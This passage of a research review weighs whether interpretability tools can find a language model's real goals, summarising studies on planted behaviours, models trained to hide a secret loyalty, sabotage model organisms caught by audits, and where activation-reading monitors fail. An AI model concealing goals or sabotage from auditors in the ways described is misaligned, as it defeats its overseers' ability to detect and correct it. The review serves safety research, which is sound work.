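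The model repeatedly reread the instructions and compared them with the code written so far, rather than carrying the goal forward from word to word. When the researchers changed what a larger set of 250 heads read from the instructions, the model switched to the substituted step about 94 percent of the time. But a goal acquired in training has no instructions to reread, so it might have a quite different form inside the network. The researchers also tried the method on a model with emergent misalignment, but they offer only examples of what it produced.

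A stated goal may also leave some of a system's conduct unexplained. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had a language model move through a grid to a given square. They could decode roughly where the model and the target were, and some of the model's planned moves, from its internal activity. The model still picked up a key in 17 percent of runs in grids where the key opened nothing.

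### Why planted goals may be easier to find

Training a model on one narrow subject leaves unusually clear traces. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared a model's internal activity on random web text before and after such training, and the difference often revealed the subject. For example, adding this difference to the internal activity of a model that had learned false facts about cakes made the model write about baking when asked for a joke. An AI investigator with this information did more than twice as well at identifying the general purpose of the training as one without it. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces.

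In *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026), researchers planted the same oddity by seven methods. One group of models, for instance, kept mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. The researchers adjusted the training so that the models in each group showed their oddity about equally often, but the oddity was much easier to read in some models than in others. It was often among the hardest to read when the researchers had worked it into the model's normal later training, which is closer to how an unintended goal would arise.

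Concealment also makes the task harder. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with planted behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to confess. An AI investigator that could only converse with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5 percent of attempts. The best tool, which sampled the model's continuations of many different texts rather than reading its internals, raised this to 58 percent. With the models hardest to investigate, most tools lowered the success rate, and none raised it by more than about two percentage points.

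Tools that reveal planted behaviours can fail on natural ones. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor access to three such tools, including Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' autoencoder, and asked it to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of the tools made the predictor more accurate than it was with the transcript alone. The autoencoder's output usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but it linked them as cause and effect for only 0.6 percent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

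Karvonen and colleagues' explanation is that a planted secret appears as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation, whereas natural behaviours usually result from something in the prompt, which a reader can see anyway. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes a related formal argument that reading a model's internal activity can beat reading the transcript only if the model contains something the conversation does not, such as a secret learned in fine-tuning. A proxy goal learned in training would also be absent from the conversation, so these failures do not show that such a goal is impossible to find. But it might not stand out as a single concept the way a secret password does.

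Developers most need to know what a model would do in a situation they have not tried. Bazzani and Mossing improved the autoencoder in several ways, but it became no better at detecting whether a misleading mark had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that internal activity may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) gives more reason for hope, because it reports internal representations through which a change affected the model's later text.

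A stronger test would use goals that nobody had planted. One group of investigators would examine a normally trained model's internals, while a second group would read only its transcripts. Both would then predict the model's choices in conflict tests that neither they nor the model had seen. If the first group did clearly better, non-identifiability from behaviour would matter less, because developers would have another source of evidence. That would support optimists if the group usually found the intended goal and the model then acted on it, and pessimists if it usually found a proxy, though developers would then know what to fix. If the first group did no better, developers would still depend on behaviour, but this result would not show which goals the models had.

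### Results that would leave the dispute where it is

Another proof that many goals fit the same data would do little to change the weight, because both sides already accept this. Another model that explains human ethics well would also change it little, since pessimists also expect capable systems to understand what people want. If researchers searched thousands of prompts and found one that produced sabotage, they would show that the model can be led into it, but both sides would already expect a long enough search to find such a prompt.

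Some useful safety research also favours neither view. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) compared a model's answers at successive points in training to infer what the reward encouraged. Their method accounted for more than 90 percent of the behaviour of several reward models and exposed unintended incentives, such as greater willingness to discuss illegal acts. Developers could use it to correct a faulty reward, but it cannot show which of two goals a model has if both lead to the same answers throughout training.

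In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI investigator identified three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and raised no false alarm about two harmless ones. This is reassuring about current audits, but the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, and pessimists mainly fear a system that does hide it.
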